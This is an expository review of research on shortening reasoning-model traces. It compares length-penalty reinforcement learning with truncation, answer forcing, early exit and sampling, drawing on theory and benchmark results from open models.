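# Does length-penalty training teach a reasoning model anything that truncation and sampling cannot?

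## The question and the methods compared

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Traces are made of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A trace for a competition mathematics problem often runs past ten thousand tokens, and each token takes computing time to generate. Researchers have tried to shorten traces in two ways. One is to train the model further by reinforcement learning, with a reward that favours short correct responses. The other is to leave the model unchanged and cut its traces off, stop them early, or sample several and keep a short one.

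Setting a cutoff is trivial, while length-penalty training takes hardware, data and some care. If a cutoff or a few extra samples gave the same accuracy for the same number of tokens, the training would be little more than a convenience. Otherwise, the training has changed how the model reasons, and it is worth knowing how. The evidence comes mostly from open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters working on mathematics, science questions and code, so it applies only indirectly to the largest current systems.

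### Why traces are long

Long traces are a by-product of training on answers that a program can check. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a base language model by having it write 16 responses to each question. A program checked each answer against the known result in mathematics or against test cases in programming. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the working and the answer were each placed between the right markers. The training algorithm made responses more probable when their reward was above the average for their group. Over 10,400 training steps, the responses grew steadily longer, and the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write "wait" and go back over earlier steps.

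This scheme did not penalize length, so a recheck that corrected one answer in a hundred was worth keeping, even if it wasted tokens the other ninety-nine times. DeepSeek later distilled its large model into smaller ones, and Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, list these distilled models among the most common starting points for work on brevity. In such work, the "original model" means the reasoning model before any training for shorter output.

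The waste soon became known as overthinking. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked the model QwQ-32B-Preview to add 2 and 3. It produced 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first solution was correct and took only 39 tokens. On three sets of mathematics problems, when the models they studied reached the right answer, it was already in the first solution more than 92% of the time. The models also produced more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones, although they used more tokens in total on the hard ones.

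More recently, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sampled 16 traces per question from six open models, cut each trace roughly every 256 tokens, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. They then found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that cut, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9 percentage points lower than at the cut. Part of that 9-point difference is probably due to chance, because the cut was chosen after the fact as the best of many noisy estimates.

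Some of the extra length is useful. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained families of models under length penalties of varying strength and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. As traces grew longer, a model's most common answer across repeated samples kept improving, but individual samples differed from it more often.

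### The length penalty

A length penalty is a term in the training reward that makes longer responses score lower. The standard form comes from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*:

reward = correct × (1 − α · f(length))

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The function f compares a response with the other correct responses to the same problem:

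f(length) = σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct responses' lengths, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the correct responses to a problem average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.2, a correct response of 3,000 tokens receives a reward of about 0.95, a correct response of 5,000 tokens receives about 0.85, and a wrong response of any length receives 0.

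A long correct response always earns more than a short wrong one, because the reward for a correct answer never falls below 1 − α. The penalty compares each response's length with that of other correct responses to the same problem, so a 10,000-token solution to a hard problem loses little if the other correct solutions are about as long. Setting α to zero removes the length penalty and leaves ordinary training on correctness.

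The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct and how long the response is. Two correct responses of equal length therefore score the same, even if one skips its final recheck and the other takes a more direct route and then rechecks. This means we cannot tell from the reward alone what the training teaches.

The simplest variant is a training cap, which gives zero reward to any response over a fixed limit and ignores length below it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, call this "truncation", a word others use for cutting off a finished model's response at inference. Unlike a cutoff at inference, a training cap changes the model and therefore what it will write next time. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) covers further designs, including L1, which trains a model to hit a token target given in the prompt, and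 a penalty from the developer Kimi that ranks each response against others sampled for the same problem. Some newer designs also penalize length more on problems that the model usually solves.

### Shortening without training

Truncation at inference ends the text at a set token count, whether or not an answer has appeared. Arora and Zanette used it as a baseline, with limits from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and scored every unfinished response as wrong, even if the model had worked out the answer but not yet stated it. Answer forcing is more lenient because it makes the model give its best answer so far. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), who call it budget forcing in *s1*, append the marker that ends the thinking, optionally followed by the words "Final Answer:".

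An early-exit rule monitors the reasoning trace during generation and determines when to end it. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides such rules into four parts: a schedule of checkpoints, a verifier that estimates whether the trace so far suffices for an answer, a stopping rule that acts on the estimate, and the marker that ends the thinking. Some verifiers read the model's internal activations, which takes little compute once someone has trained a classifier to do it. Others prompt the model for a provisional answer at each checkpoint, and the trace ends when successive answers agree. These answers use extra tokens, and on programming tasks, where an answer averages around 600 tokens, the overhead led Nguyen and colleagues to leave these verifiers out of their comparison. Verifiers can also use the model's uncertainty about its next token,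 which takes less compute than generating provisional answers.

Early exit can fail by stopping before the model has worked out the answer. It can also fail after a well-timed stop, because the model may keep deriving and checking in the space meant for its answer. To find out how much a perfect stopping rule could save, researchers such as Guan and colleagues choose the stopping point using the full trace or the right answer. Deployed rules don't have that information, so the result is an upper bound on what they can save.

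The remaining method draws several traces and keeps a short one. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) has the model write k traces in parallel, stops them all as soon as the first m have finished, and takes a vote among those m. With m = 1, the first trace to finish supplies the answer. The user waits less, but the method usually takes more compute than one ordinary trace. If k is 8 and the shortest trace takes 5,000 tokens, the model has written 40,000. The saving of up to 40% that Hassid and colleagues report is relative to a majority vote over complete traces.

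Asking a model to be brief is easier than any of these methods but less dependable. Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) added "be concise" to the prompt for five small models in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Output length on grade-school word problems fell by 11.5% on average, but only from 306 tokens to 304 for a model specialised in mathematics.

### Four effects to tell apart

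The simplest explanation for a trained model's shorter traces is that the model stops sooner. It may reason as before but skip the rechecking at the end. The tokens it would save are the slack, which are those written after the point from which every forced answer matches the trace's final answer. In a hypothetical 4,000-token trace whose forced answers match the final answer from token 2,500 onward, the slack is 1,500 tokens. A well-timed early exit could remove all of it without training, and forcing the answer at a fixed token count could remove some.

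Training might instead favour short traces that the model already produced. When a model answers the same question 16 times, the lengths vary a good deal. Munkhbat and colleagues found that 8.37% of DeepSeekMath-7B's correct solutions to grade-school problems were less than half its average length. Training could raise that share without creating any new way of solving problems, and sampling several traces and keeping a short one imitates the change directly. But in their data the length saved grew only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each further cut of the same size multiplies the number of samples needed. Almost any text also has some tiny probability under ordinary sampling, so saying that a model could already produce a short solution means little without saying how many samples it takes to find it.

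A trained model might also reach the answer in fewer tokens. In the imaginary example, forced answers would settle at token 1,800 instead of 2,500. Truncation, answer forcing and early exit cannot produce this effect, because they keep the opening of the original trace word for word (which Nguyen and colleagues call prefix-preserving) and only choose where it ends. Sampling can produce it if the original model sometimes takes the shorter route. This is the best candidate of the four effects for something new, but only where the trained model's route is shorter than those in the original model's own short samples.

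Finally, training might teach difficulty-adaptive allocation: spending few tokens on easy problems and many on hard ones without being told which is which. The original model already does some of this. In *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model spent 2.4 times as many tokens on the problems it found hardest as on those it found easiest, before any length penalty. The test is therefore whether training changes this pattern. A single fixed cap cannot imitate such a change, because it cuts long traces on hard problems, where tokens are most needed, and leaves short traces on easy problems untouched. An early-exit rule can adapt, because it stops the model sooner when its signal appears sooner. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts rules that halt when uncertainty drops as a form of adaptive reasoning.

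Using more tokens on harder problems is only a rough ideal. In experiments with Qwen3 models, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length affected accuracy mainly on questions that the model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. This suggests that long traces help little on problems that are far too hard for the model.

### Two positions

One view is that brevity rewards mainly elicit a short style the model already had. Munkhbat and colleagues describe a "latent ability to reason more concisely". They trained models on their own shortest correct solutions, including some generated with a few worked examples in the prompt. Output fell by 30% on average across five model families, with average accuracy unchanged. On this view training is still useful, because it builds the benefit of repeated sampling into a single response. Length penalties also work quickly,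 which supports this view. Arora and Zanette needed only 100 reinforcement learning steps, which surprised them. But Munkhbat and colleagues used no length penalty, and their models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and wrote a few hundred tokens per answer, with no long search or repeated rechecking to remove. Their results therefore apply to length-penalty training of reasoning models only by analogy.

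The opposing view is that the training teaches the model to judge how much thinking a problem needs. Arora and Zanette write that the model "learns when to stop thinking", and Xiang and colleagues say their penalty teaches models to "internalize problem difficulty". The main evidence is that savings vary with the problem, which would not happen with a uniform cut. With α at 0.2, Arora and Zanette cut tokens by 77% on grade-school problems and by 22% on AIME, compared with the same training without a penalty.

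However, a model that merely learned to stop soon after its first solution might also save most on the easiest problems, without estimating difficulty, because Chen and colleagues found the most repeated solutions there. Uneven savings therefore fit both views. A comparison at equal length would help distinguish them. If training mostly elicits an existing ability, the original model's own short samples should match the trained model's accuracy, and their answers should settle about as early. If training instils a judgement about when to stop, the trained model should allocate length across problems better than selecting samples or cutting at a fixed length can. If an early-exit rule matched the trained model, the signal for when to stop would have been present in the original model, but training might still have taught the model to act on it, so the second view would remain possible.

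## What theory says stopping, sampling and training can each do

Besides any penalty on length, reinforcement learning often includes a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the original. With this drift penalty, a formula gives the best result that training could reach. Real training falls short of it, but the formula shows whether sampling or stopping could reproduce a given effect of a length penalty, and what that would require.

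### The best possible result of training

Let p(trace) be the probability that the original model writes a given trace, and q(trace) the probability that the trained model writes it. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over the traces that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. Training maximizes

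average reward − β · KL(q, p)

where β sets the strength of the drift penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, find the maximum by rewriting this objective. Any reward equals β · log(exp(reward/β)), so the two terms merge into a single average over the trained model's traces:

−β · average of log( q(trace) / (p(trace) · exp(reward/β)) )

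The products p(trace) · exp(reward/β) do not add up to 1 over all traces, but dividing each of them by their sum, Z, gives a proper probability distribution, q*. The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(q, q*). Training has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q equals q*:

q*(trace) = p(trace) · exp(reward/β) / Z

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for training on answers a program can check, and adds that the widely used algorithms PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective.

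The formula only reweights the original model's traces. It multiplies each trace's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so a trace that starts with zero probability still has zero at the end. Sampling can therefore produce the same result by drawing a trace from the original model, keeping it with probability exp((reward − highest possible reward)/β), and otherwise drawing again. The kept traces follow q* exactly. Korbak and colleagues describe training and this kind of filtering as two ways of approximating the same target.

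This limit on training rules out very little, because a language model gives every finite text a probability above zero, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*.

### One penalty on two problems

In this example with invented numbers, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.05 for every 1,000 tokens, and β is 0.1. The original model sometimes solves the easy problem in 1,000 tokens but never solves the hard one in fewer than 8,000.

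| Problem | Trace | Tokens | Reward | Original share | Share after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | short, correct | 1,000 | 0.95 | 10% | 85% |
| Easy | long, correct | 8,000 | 0.60 | 60% | 15% |
| Easy | wrong | 12,000 | −0.60 | 30% | under 0.01% |
| Hard | long, correct | 8,000 | 0.60 | 50% | over 99.99% |
| Hard | wrong | 12,000 | −0.60 | 50% | under 0.01% |

On the easy problem, the short trace has a weight of 0.1 × exp(9.5), or about 1,336, and the long correct trace has a weight of 0.6 × exp(6), or about 242. The wrong trace's weight is close to zero. The short trace gets 85% of the total weight (1,336/1,578), and the average length falls from 8,500 tokens to about 2,070. On the hard problem, the average falls only from 10,000 tokens to 8,000, because there is no short correct trace.

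The length penalty doesn't cause even that smaller fall. Wu, Xuan and colleagues show that a reward for correctness alone multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor, so it removes wrong traces without favouring shorter correct ones. In the example, such a reward would bring the easy problem down to 7,000 tokens and the hard one to 8,000. The length penalty then cuts the easy problem to 2,070 tokens and leaves the hard one at 8,000.

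The adaptation ratio is the average length on hard problems divided by the average length on easy ones. Here it rises from 1.2 to 3.9, although the penalty per token was the same for both problems and the reward did not measure difficulty. Savings can therefore also be largest on easy problems because the original model already had short correct traces for those problems but not for hard ones.

The assumption that wrong traces are longer is realistic. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) measured a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519. On AIME 2024, the averages were 7,462 and 14,269. Some of the gap probably arises because harder problems produce both longer traces and more mistakes.

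A uniform penalty can sometimes do harm. At 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a correct trace earns less than a wrong one if it is more than 20,000 tokens longer, so on very hard problems the formula would favour a short wrong answer. Arora and Zanette's bounded penalty avoids this by design. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers accuracy, and gives a mismatch between penalty and difficulty as one of two causes.

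### What sampling costs

Sampling the original model until a trace passes the filter would reproduce the ideal result on the easy problem, but it takes 8.5 draws on average. At 8,500 tokens per draw, each answer would take about 72,000 tokens, compared with 2,070 for the ideally trained model.

Drawing ten traces in parallel and cancelling the rest when the first one finishes uses fewer tokens. The chance that at least one of the ten is short is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and in that case the model writes about 10,000 tokens in total. In the other 35% of cases, the first trace to finish takes 8,000 tokens, so the model writes 80,000 in total. The average is about 34,000 tokens, four times as many as a single ordinary trace uses. The user's wait falls to about 3,400 tokens on average.

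One could instead abandon any trace that passes 1,000 tokens and start again. This takes an average of 10,000 tokens on the easy problem but never finishes on the hard one, so the method works only for someone who already knows which problems are easy.

The number of draws needed to find a short trace rises quickly as short traces become rarer. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that a response with probability p takes 1/p draws to find on average, and that N draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. If the short trace appeared once in 1,000 draws instead of once in ten, finding it would take 1,000 draws on average, every time someone asked the question. Training also takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once.

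Sampling also lacks the answer key that training had. The filter above uses each trace's reward, which depends on whether the answer is right. A deployed system can identify the shortest trace but not the correct ones. In the worked example this makes no difference, because every 1,000-token trace is correct. If half of them were wrong, taking the first trace to finish would usually mean a 50% chance of a wrong answer. Ideal training would still favour the short correct traces over the short wrong ones by about 22,000 to 1. A vote among several short traces would help only if the wrong ones gave different answers from each other.

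The trained model has no answer key for a new problem either. Training with a key helps there only if what the model learned carries over. A reward at inference needs a substitute for the key. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares how probable the model finds an answer after a prompt that announces excellent reasoning and after one that announces wrong reasoning. This comparison relies on the model's own probabilities, which can favor a wrong answer.

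### Why adjusting one token at a time is not enough

It would be much cheaper to write a single trace and adjust each next-token probability on the way, so that the finished trace follows q*. The exact adjustment is easy to state. The new probability of a token is proportional to

p(token | text so far) × average of exp(reward/β) over everything the original model might write after it

The second factor is the problem, because it depends on every possible continuation.

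Suppose the original model begins its trace on the easy problem with "First" half the time and "Let" half the time. After "First", 20% of traces are short and correct, 50% are long and correct, and 30% are wrong. After "Let", 70% are long and correct and 30% are wrong. Together these give the shares in the table. The second factor is about ten times larger for "First" than for "Let", so ideal training raises the probability of "First" from 50% to 91%. A rule that uses only the two next-token probabilities provides no basis for preferring either word, because both probabilities are 50%.

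The length penalty itself does not help such a rule, because it is the same 0.00005 for every token and cancels out when the rule compares one continuing token with another. At most, it makes ending the trace slightly more attractive, by a factor of 1.0005 per token in this example. Nearly all of the penalty's effect comes through the continuations.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove a precise version of this for a different reward, the logarithm of the trace's own probability under the original model. The ideal result is then the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole trace to a power α = 1 + 1/β and rescales. The cheap imitation is to lower the sampling temperature, which raises each next-token probability to the same power separately. For any two candidate tokens a and b, the odds under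 the two methods differ by a factor of

exp( (1 − α) · (H(a) − H(b)) )

where H, the Rényi entropy of order α, measures how scattered the continuations after a token are. The methods agree only when the continuations after both tokens are equally scattered. Otherwise the power distribution gives less weight than low temperature does to the token with more scattered continuations.

Tomihari and Sato also consider samplers that build a trace token by token and correct their errors with weights. They show that a single next-token rule keeps those weights as steady as possible at each step, and that computing that rule requires summing over all continuations.

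Tan and colleagues extend the argument to any reward that is a sum of per-token scores. They call the missing factor the "future correction" and show that ignoring it gives exact results only at the last token. Their method scores chunks of text instead of single tokens, which reduces their bound on the total error roughly in proportion to the chunk length. Training does not automatically solve the problem. According to *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a model trained to match low-temperature next-token probabilities learns only those probabilities, however much weight the training gives to the better answers.

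A next-token model can still represent q*, because any distribution over whole traces breaks down into next-token probabilities, which a trained model can store. Ideal training would build the average over continuations into the weights, so that the model starts with "First" without exploring where each opening leads. Tomihari and Sato do something similar when they train a model on traces from a slow sampler and then let it generate text normally. The proofs also do not rule out an untrained model that gets information about the continuation from another source. For example, a classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts the remaining length of the trace could supply part of the missing factor.

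### What a stopping rule can change

Suppose the forced answers in the easy problem's long correct traces settle at token 5,000, which leaves 3,000 tokens of slack. A perfect stopping rule with full hindsight cuts these traces to 5,000 tokens. It cannot replace them with the 1,000-token trace, because the model has already taken the long route. The correct traces would then average about 4,400 tokens, more than twice the 2,070 that ideal reweighting reaches by changing which route the model takes.

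Reweighting can also imitate stopping, because the original model could write a trace that ends at token 5,000. Ending there instead of at 8,000 raises the reward by 0.15, which multiplies the odds by exp(1.5), or about 4.5. If the original model stopped there one time in 100, the trained model would do so about four times in 100. A drift penalty this strong therefore makes early stopping common only if the original model already did it fairly often. An external stopping rule works however rarely the original model stopped early, because the rule inserts the end-of-thinking marker itself.

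### How real training departs from the formula

The formula predicts much larger accuracy gains than training produces. With β at 0.1, a reward for correctness multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000, so a model that solved a problem one time in 100 would go on to solve it more than 99% of the time. Wu, Xuan and colleagues examined ProRL, a long reinforcement learning run that started from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.5% to 65.4%. The formula also implies that a reward for correctness should never make a solvable problem unsolvable. But when they gave a later ProRL model and the original thousands of attempts at each question, the trained model failed on 175 questions that the original had solved, and solved 48 that the original never did.

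Many training runs leave out the drift penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. Korbak and colleagues show that without a drift penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the traces with the highest reward, however rare they were. Under a length penalty, the highest reward usually goes to a response that states the right answer with no reasoning. Real runs end long before reaching that optimum, so the length of the run limits the drift instead.

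Other runs keep the penalty but regularly reset its reference point, so it measures drift from a recent version of the model instead of the original. Huang and colleagues analyse this practice, which the developers of the Kimi models follow. If each round were solved perfectly, the probability of a trace after t rounds would be proportional to p(trace) · exp(t · reward/β). In the worked example, each round multiplies the odds of the short trace against the long correct one by 33. After four rounds, a short trace that takes a million draws on average to sample from the original model would be twice as common as the long correct ones.

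Something like this does happen to correct answers. In tests by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, the original model solved none of one set of graph-colouring puzzles on a single attempt and needed 4,096 attempts per puzzle to solve 90% of them. ProRL, which used resets, solved 88% on the first attempt. The same mathematics applies to a reward that favours brevity.

In theory, four rounds with β at 0.1 give the same result as one round with β at 0.025. In practice the two do not seem interchangeable, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that starting with a weaker drift penalty failed to replace resets. Huang and colleagues offer a possible reason. With a weak penalty or none, training can push the best response's probability close to zero even while the average reward rises, because it first shifts probability to responses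 that are merely good. They construct a case in which the original model gives a best response with a probability of at least one in six. Sampling finds one within a few draws, but the number of steps a basic training algorithm needs grows exponentially as the result is required to be closer to the optimum. They prove that resets prevent this if each round comes close enough to its own optimum.

Training can also miss rare traces, because it uses only the responses sampled from the model. If a short trace has a probability of one in 1,000, a group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing it. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) shows, in a simplified model of training, that a correct trace missing from the sample loses probability at that update because the rewarded traces gain at its expense, which makes it even less likely to appear in the next sample. *SAGE* (2026) similarly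 argues that with a fixed reference point, rarely sampled lines of reasoning remain effectively unreachable. Whether a rare short trace becomes more or less likely may therefore depend on whether the model happens to produce it early in training.

The formula's largest omission is that it treats each problem separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Fatemi and colleagues found that further training on a very small set of problems shortened a model's reasoning considerably, so a shorter style does spread beyond the training set. This could make training more powerful than the formula suggests. A model that learned a direct route on one problem might use it on another, where the original model would almost never have found it and sampling would take an impractical number of attempts.

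Length-penalty training could also do harm if brevity learned on easy problems spread to hard ones that have no short correct trace. In the worked example, doubling the length penalty would not reduce accuracy on either problem. But Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at intermediate lengths, which implies that real penalties can reduce it. For most of the model and benchmark pairs they plotted in detail, the models that wrote the least gave more scattered answers than those that wrote at intermediate length, as one would expect if the briefest models were stopping before they had worked out an answer.

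## Cutting off the original model at the same length

The most direct test of length-penalty training is to cut off the original model at the trained model's length and compare their accuracy. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They trained two versions to give shorter responses, penalizing the less confident passages of any response that ran past a length limit. Across four sets of mathematics problems, the original model averaged 62.4% with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 31.9% with a limit of 2,048, where 93.3% of its responses hit the limit. The trained versions scored 61.0% and 62.3%, with responses averaging 1,886 and 2,026 tokens respectively.

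Training therefore seems to add roughly 30 points at about 2,000 tokens, but this comparison matches only average length. The original model was cut off at 2,048 tokens, while the trained versions had a limit of 8,192, so only they could write more on hard problems. They averaged 2,253 and 2,532 tokens on AIME, so at least some of their responses exceeded the original's limit.

The original model's score at 8,192 tokens is not its best either. It averaged 7,683 tokens on AIME under that limit, so many of its traces probably hit the limit too. A score within 1.4 points of this one may therefore be further below what the original can reach with enough tokens.

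### What a cut-off trace is worth

Zeng and colleagues themselves call the 2,048-token baseline a "strawman". Its main weakness is that a model can work out an answer and still get no credit for it. In one of their examples, the task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A trained 8-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer, 117, in 1,897 tokens. The original model also reached 117, after rechecking its work several times, but it hit the 8,192-token limit while writing out the answer and scored zero.

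In the 2,048-token test, the original model got 31.9% right although only 6.7% of its responses finished, so the scoring program must have accepted answers that the model wrote partway through unfinished responses.

The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B worked through the 1,319 grade-school problems of the GSM8K test set under very tight limits. At 256 tokens, 98.6% of its traces ran into the limit. At 512 tokens, 37.4% finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. For the rest, a program searched the text for an answer and, if it found nothing better, took the last number. This gave the right answer 31.8% of the time. The overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two groups:

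0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

Without the search, accuracy fell below 6%. Only 6.1% of responses contained a marked final answer, though many more traces had finished. A low score under a hard limit can therefore reflect unfinished traces and missing markers as much as poor reasoning.

A cut-off trace is also not always the best use of a small token budget. Qwen3 models have a second mode that answers without writing a trace, and on GSM8K with a 512-token limit it scored 93.1% using 152 tokens on average. On MATH500, Nie and colleagues found that this mode beat thinking by 68.4% to 54.8% at a limit of 2,048 tokens. Thinking did better only at 4,096 tokens, by 71.0% to 68.6%. A length-trained model that beats the original model's truncated traces may therefore still have to beat the original model with thinking switched off.

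### Forcing an answer at the limit

Answer forcing gives a fairer test, which Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) ran on three small open models in *Budget Internalization*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with caps of 4K and 8K tokens (4,096 and 8,192), and Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B with caps of 1K and 2K. They set these caps well below the length the original models usually need for AIME problems. The reward depended only on correctness and the cap, with no penalty for drifting from the original model.

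They repeated the mathematics training with three random seeds for each of the six combinations of model and cap, which gave 18 runs. They tested every run on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with three responses per problem. They also tested the models on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and LiveCodeBench, which has programming tasks with hidden tests. The GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench scores come from a single training run per model and cap, so small differences in them may be due to chance.

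The researchers allowed the original model 120 extra tokens for a forced answer on AIME, 16 on GPQA and 1,024 on LiveCodeBench. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy at 4K tokens. The limits in the two columns for the original include these extra tokens, so it could use slightly more tokens than the trained model on AIME and GPQA, and a quarter more on LiveCodeBench.

| Task | Original, cut off | Original, forced to answer | Trained with a 4K cap |
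|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.6% | 9.4% | 35.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0% | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3% | 19.8% | 31.1% |

Forcing the truncated original to give an answer adds 8.9 points on AIME, 56.2 on GPQA and 14.5 on LiveCodeBench. This closes about a quarter of the gap between the truncated original and the trained model on AIME, nearly nine tenths on GPQA, and a little over half on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA's science questions, most of what training seemed to add at this length was that the model reached an answer before the cutoff.

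Guessing accounts for part of the GPQA result. A truncated response scores zero, while a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. Since almost 96% of the original model's GPQA responses hit the limit, guessing alone could have produced about 24 of the 56 points. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing would add almost nothing to the score there.

The remaining gap on AIME is strong evidence that training did more than make the model stop sooner. If stopping sooner were the only change, the trained model's traces would look like the beginnings of the original's traces. The original, forced to answer at 4K, would then have at least as much reasoning to draw on and should score about as well. It scored 26 points lower. The original may have made as much progress but been worse at turning unfinished work into an answer, but that would have to explain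 a very large gap on a test where each answer is only a number.

Training compared less favorably with forcing on the other two models. On AIME at 2K tokens, Gemma scored 17.8% with forcing and 15.9% after training with a 2K cap, while Nemotron scored 30.6% and 35.9%. On GPQA, however, Nemotron scored 43.1% with forcing and only 20.2% after training. On code, it scored 33.3% with forcing at 3,072 total tokens, while the trained version scored 27.4% even with 4,096. Gemma's GPQA results are hard to interpret because forcing at a 4K limit lowered accuracy by 3 points, even though almost none of the original model's responses reached that limit.

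Nemotron did badly on GPQA partly because its shorter style carried over poorly from mathematics to science. After training, 72% of its GPQA responses still hit the 2K limit and scored zero. Zavidnyi and colleagues forced answers only from the original models, so for Nemotron the comparison is largely between forced answers and no answers. The same imbalance affects Qwen3.5-4B less, though its trained version still left 22% of AIME responses and 44% of LiveCodeBench responses unfinished at 4K. Forcing answers from those too would probably have widened the trained version's lead over the original.

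An earlier comparison is consistent with Qwen's AIME scores. In its developers' 2025 tests, L1 was more accurate than s1-style answer forcing at equal token budgets. L1 is given its token target before it starts reasoning, while answer forcing interrupts a trace that the model has been writing without a target.

Telling an ordinary model its budget does not remove that difference. When Zavidnyi and colleagues told the original Qwen3.5-4B that it had 4K tokens for reasoning, but let it write up to 64K, its average AIME response shortened only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400, and its accuracy stayed at 76.1%. They also trained a version with the 4K budget stated in every prompt. Stating the budget at test time cut that version's responses from 5,600 tokens to 2,500, well below the budget, and lowered its accuracy from 52.2% to 38.3%. Training can make a model respond to a stated budget, but this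 simple method did not teach the model to use the budget well.

### What happens with more room

The trained model's advantage depends on the length limit. The next table shows Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME as the limit rises. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

| Token limit | Original | Original, forced to answer | Trained with a 4K cap | Trained with an 8K cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
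| 4K | 1.1% | 9.4% | 35.9% | 24.3% |
| 8K | 7.8% | 21.7% | 44.3% | 50.2% |
| 16K | 38.9% | 45.6% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| 32K | 65.6% | 69.4% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| 64K | 78.3% | 79.4% | 48.1% | 53.7% |

The model trained with a 4K cap is 34.8 points ahead of the original at the smallest limit and 30.2 points behind at the largest. In all 18 runs, across the three models, the trained model led the original at small limits and fell behind it at large ones. The effect does not require training on mathematics problems. Training Qwen3.5-4B on 104 kinds of computer-generated puzzles with a 4K cap put it 31.1 points ahead of the original on AIME at 4K and 25.0 points behind at 64K.

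The losses were much smaller outside competition mathematics. At 64K, the model trained with a 4K cap trailed the original by 9.1 points on GPQA and 9.0 on LiveCodeBench. With an 8K cap, the losses were 2.2 and 1.0 points, compared with 24.6 on AIME. Nemotron trained with a 2K cap beat the original Nemotron by 4.0 points on GPQA at 64K. Long traces seem to matter far more for hard mathematics than for these science questions.

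This reversal also shows that training did not make Qwen3.5-4B better at math in general, because the trained model solves 48% of problems where the original solves 78%. Training may still have improved its accuracy on problems that have short solutions, which would raise its score at 4K without changing how it handles the others.

At large limits, the original model writes much longer responses than the trained one. With 64K tokens available, the original averaged 27,300 tokens on AIME, and the model trained with a 4K cap averaged just under 5,000. At a 16K limit, the trained model scored 47.6% with an average of 4,900 tokens and the forced original scored 45.6% with 14,300, so the trained model was about as accurate with roughly a third of the tokens. Someone who pays by the token would prefer the trained model at 16K, but someone who can use 32K tokens on each problem and wants as many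 right answers as possible would prefer the original.

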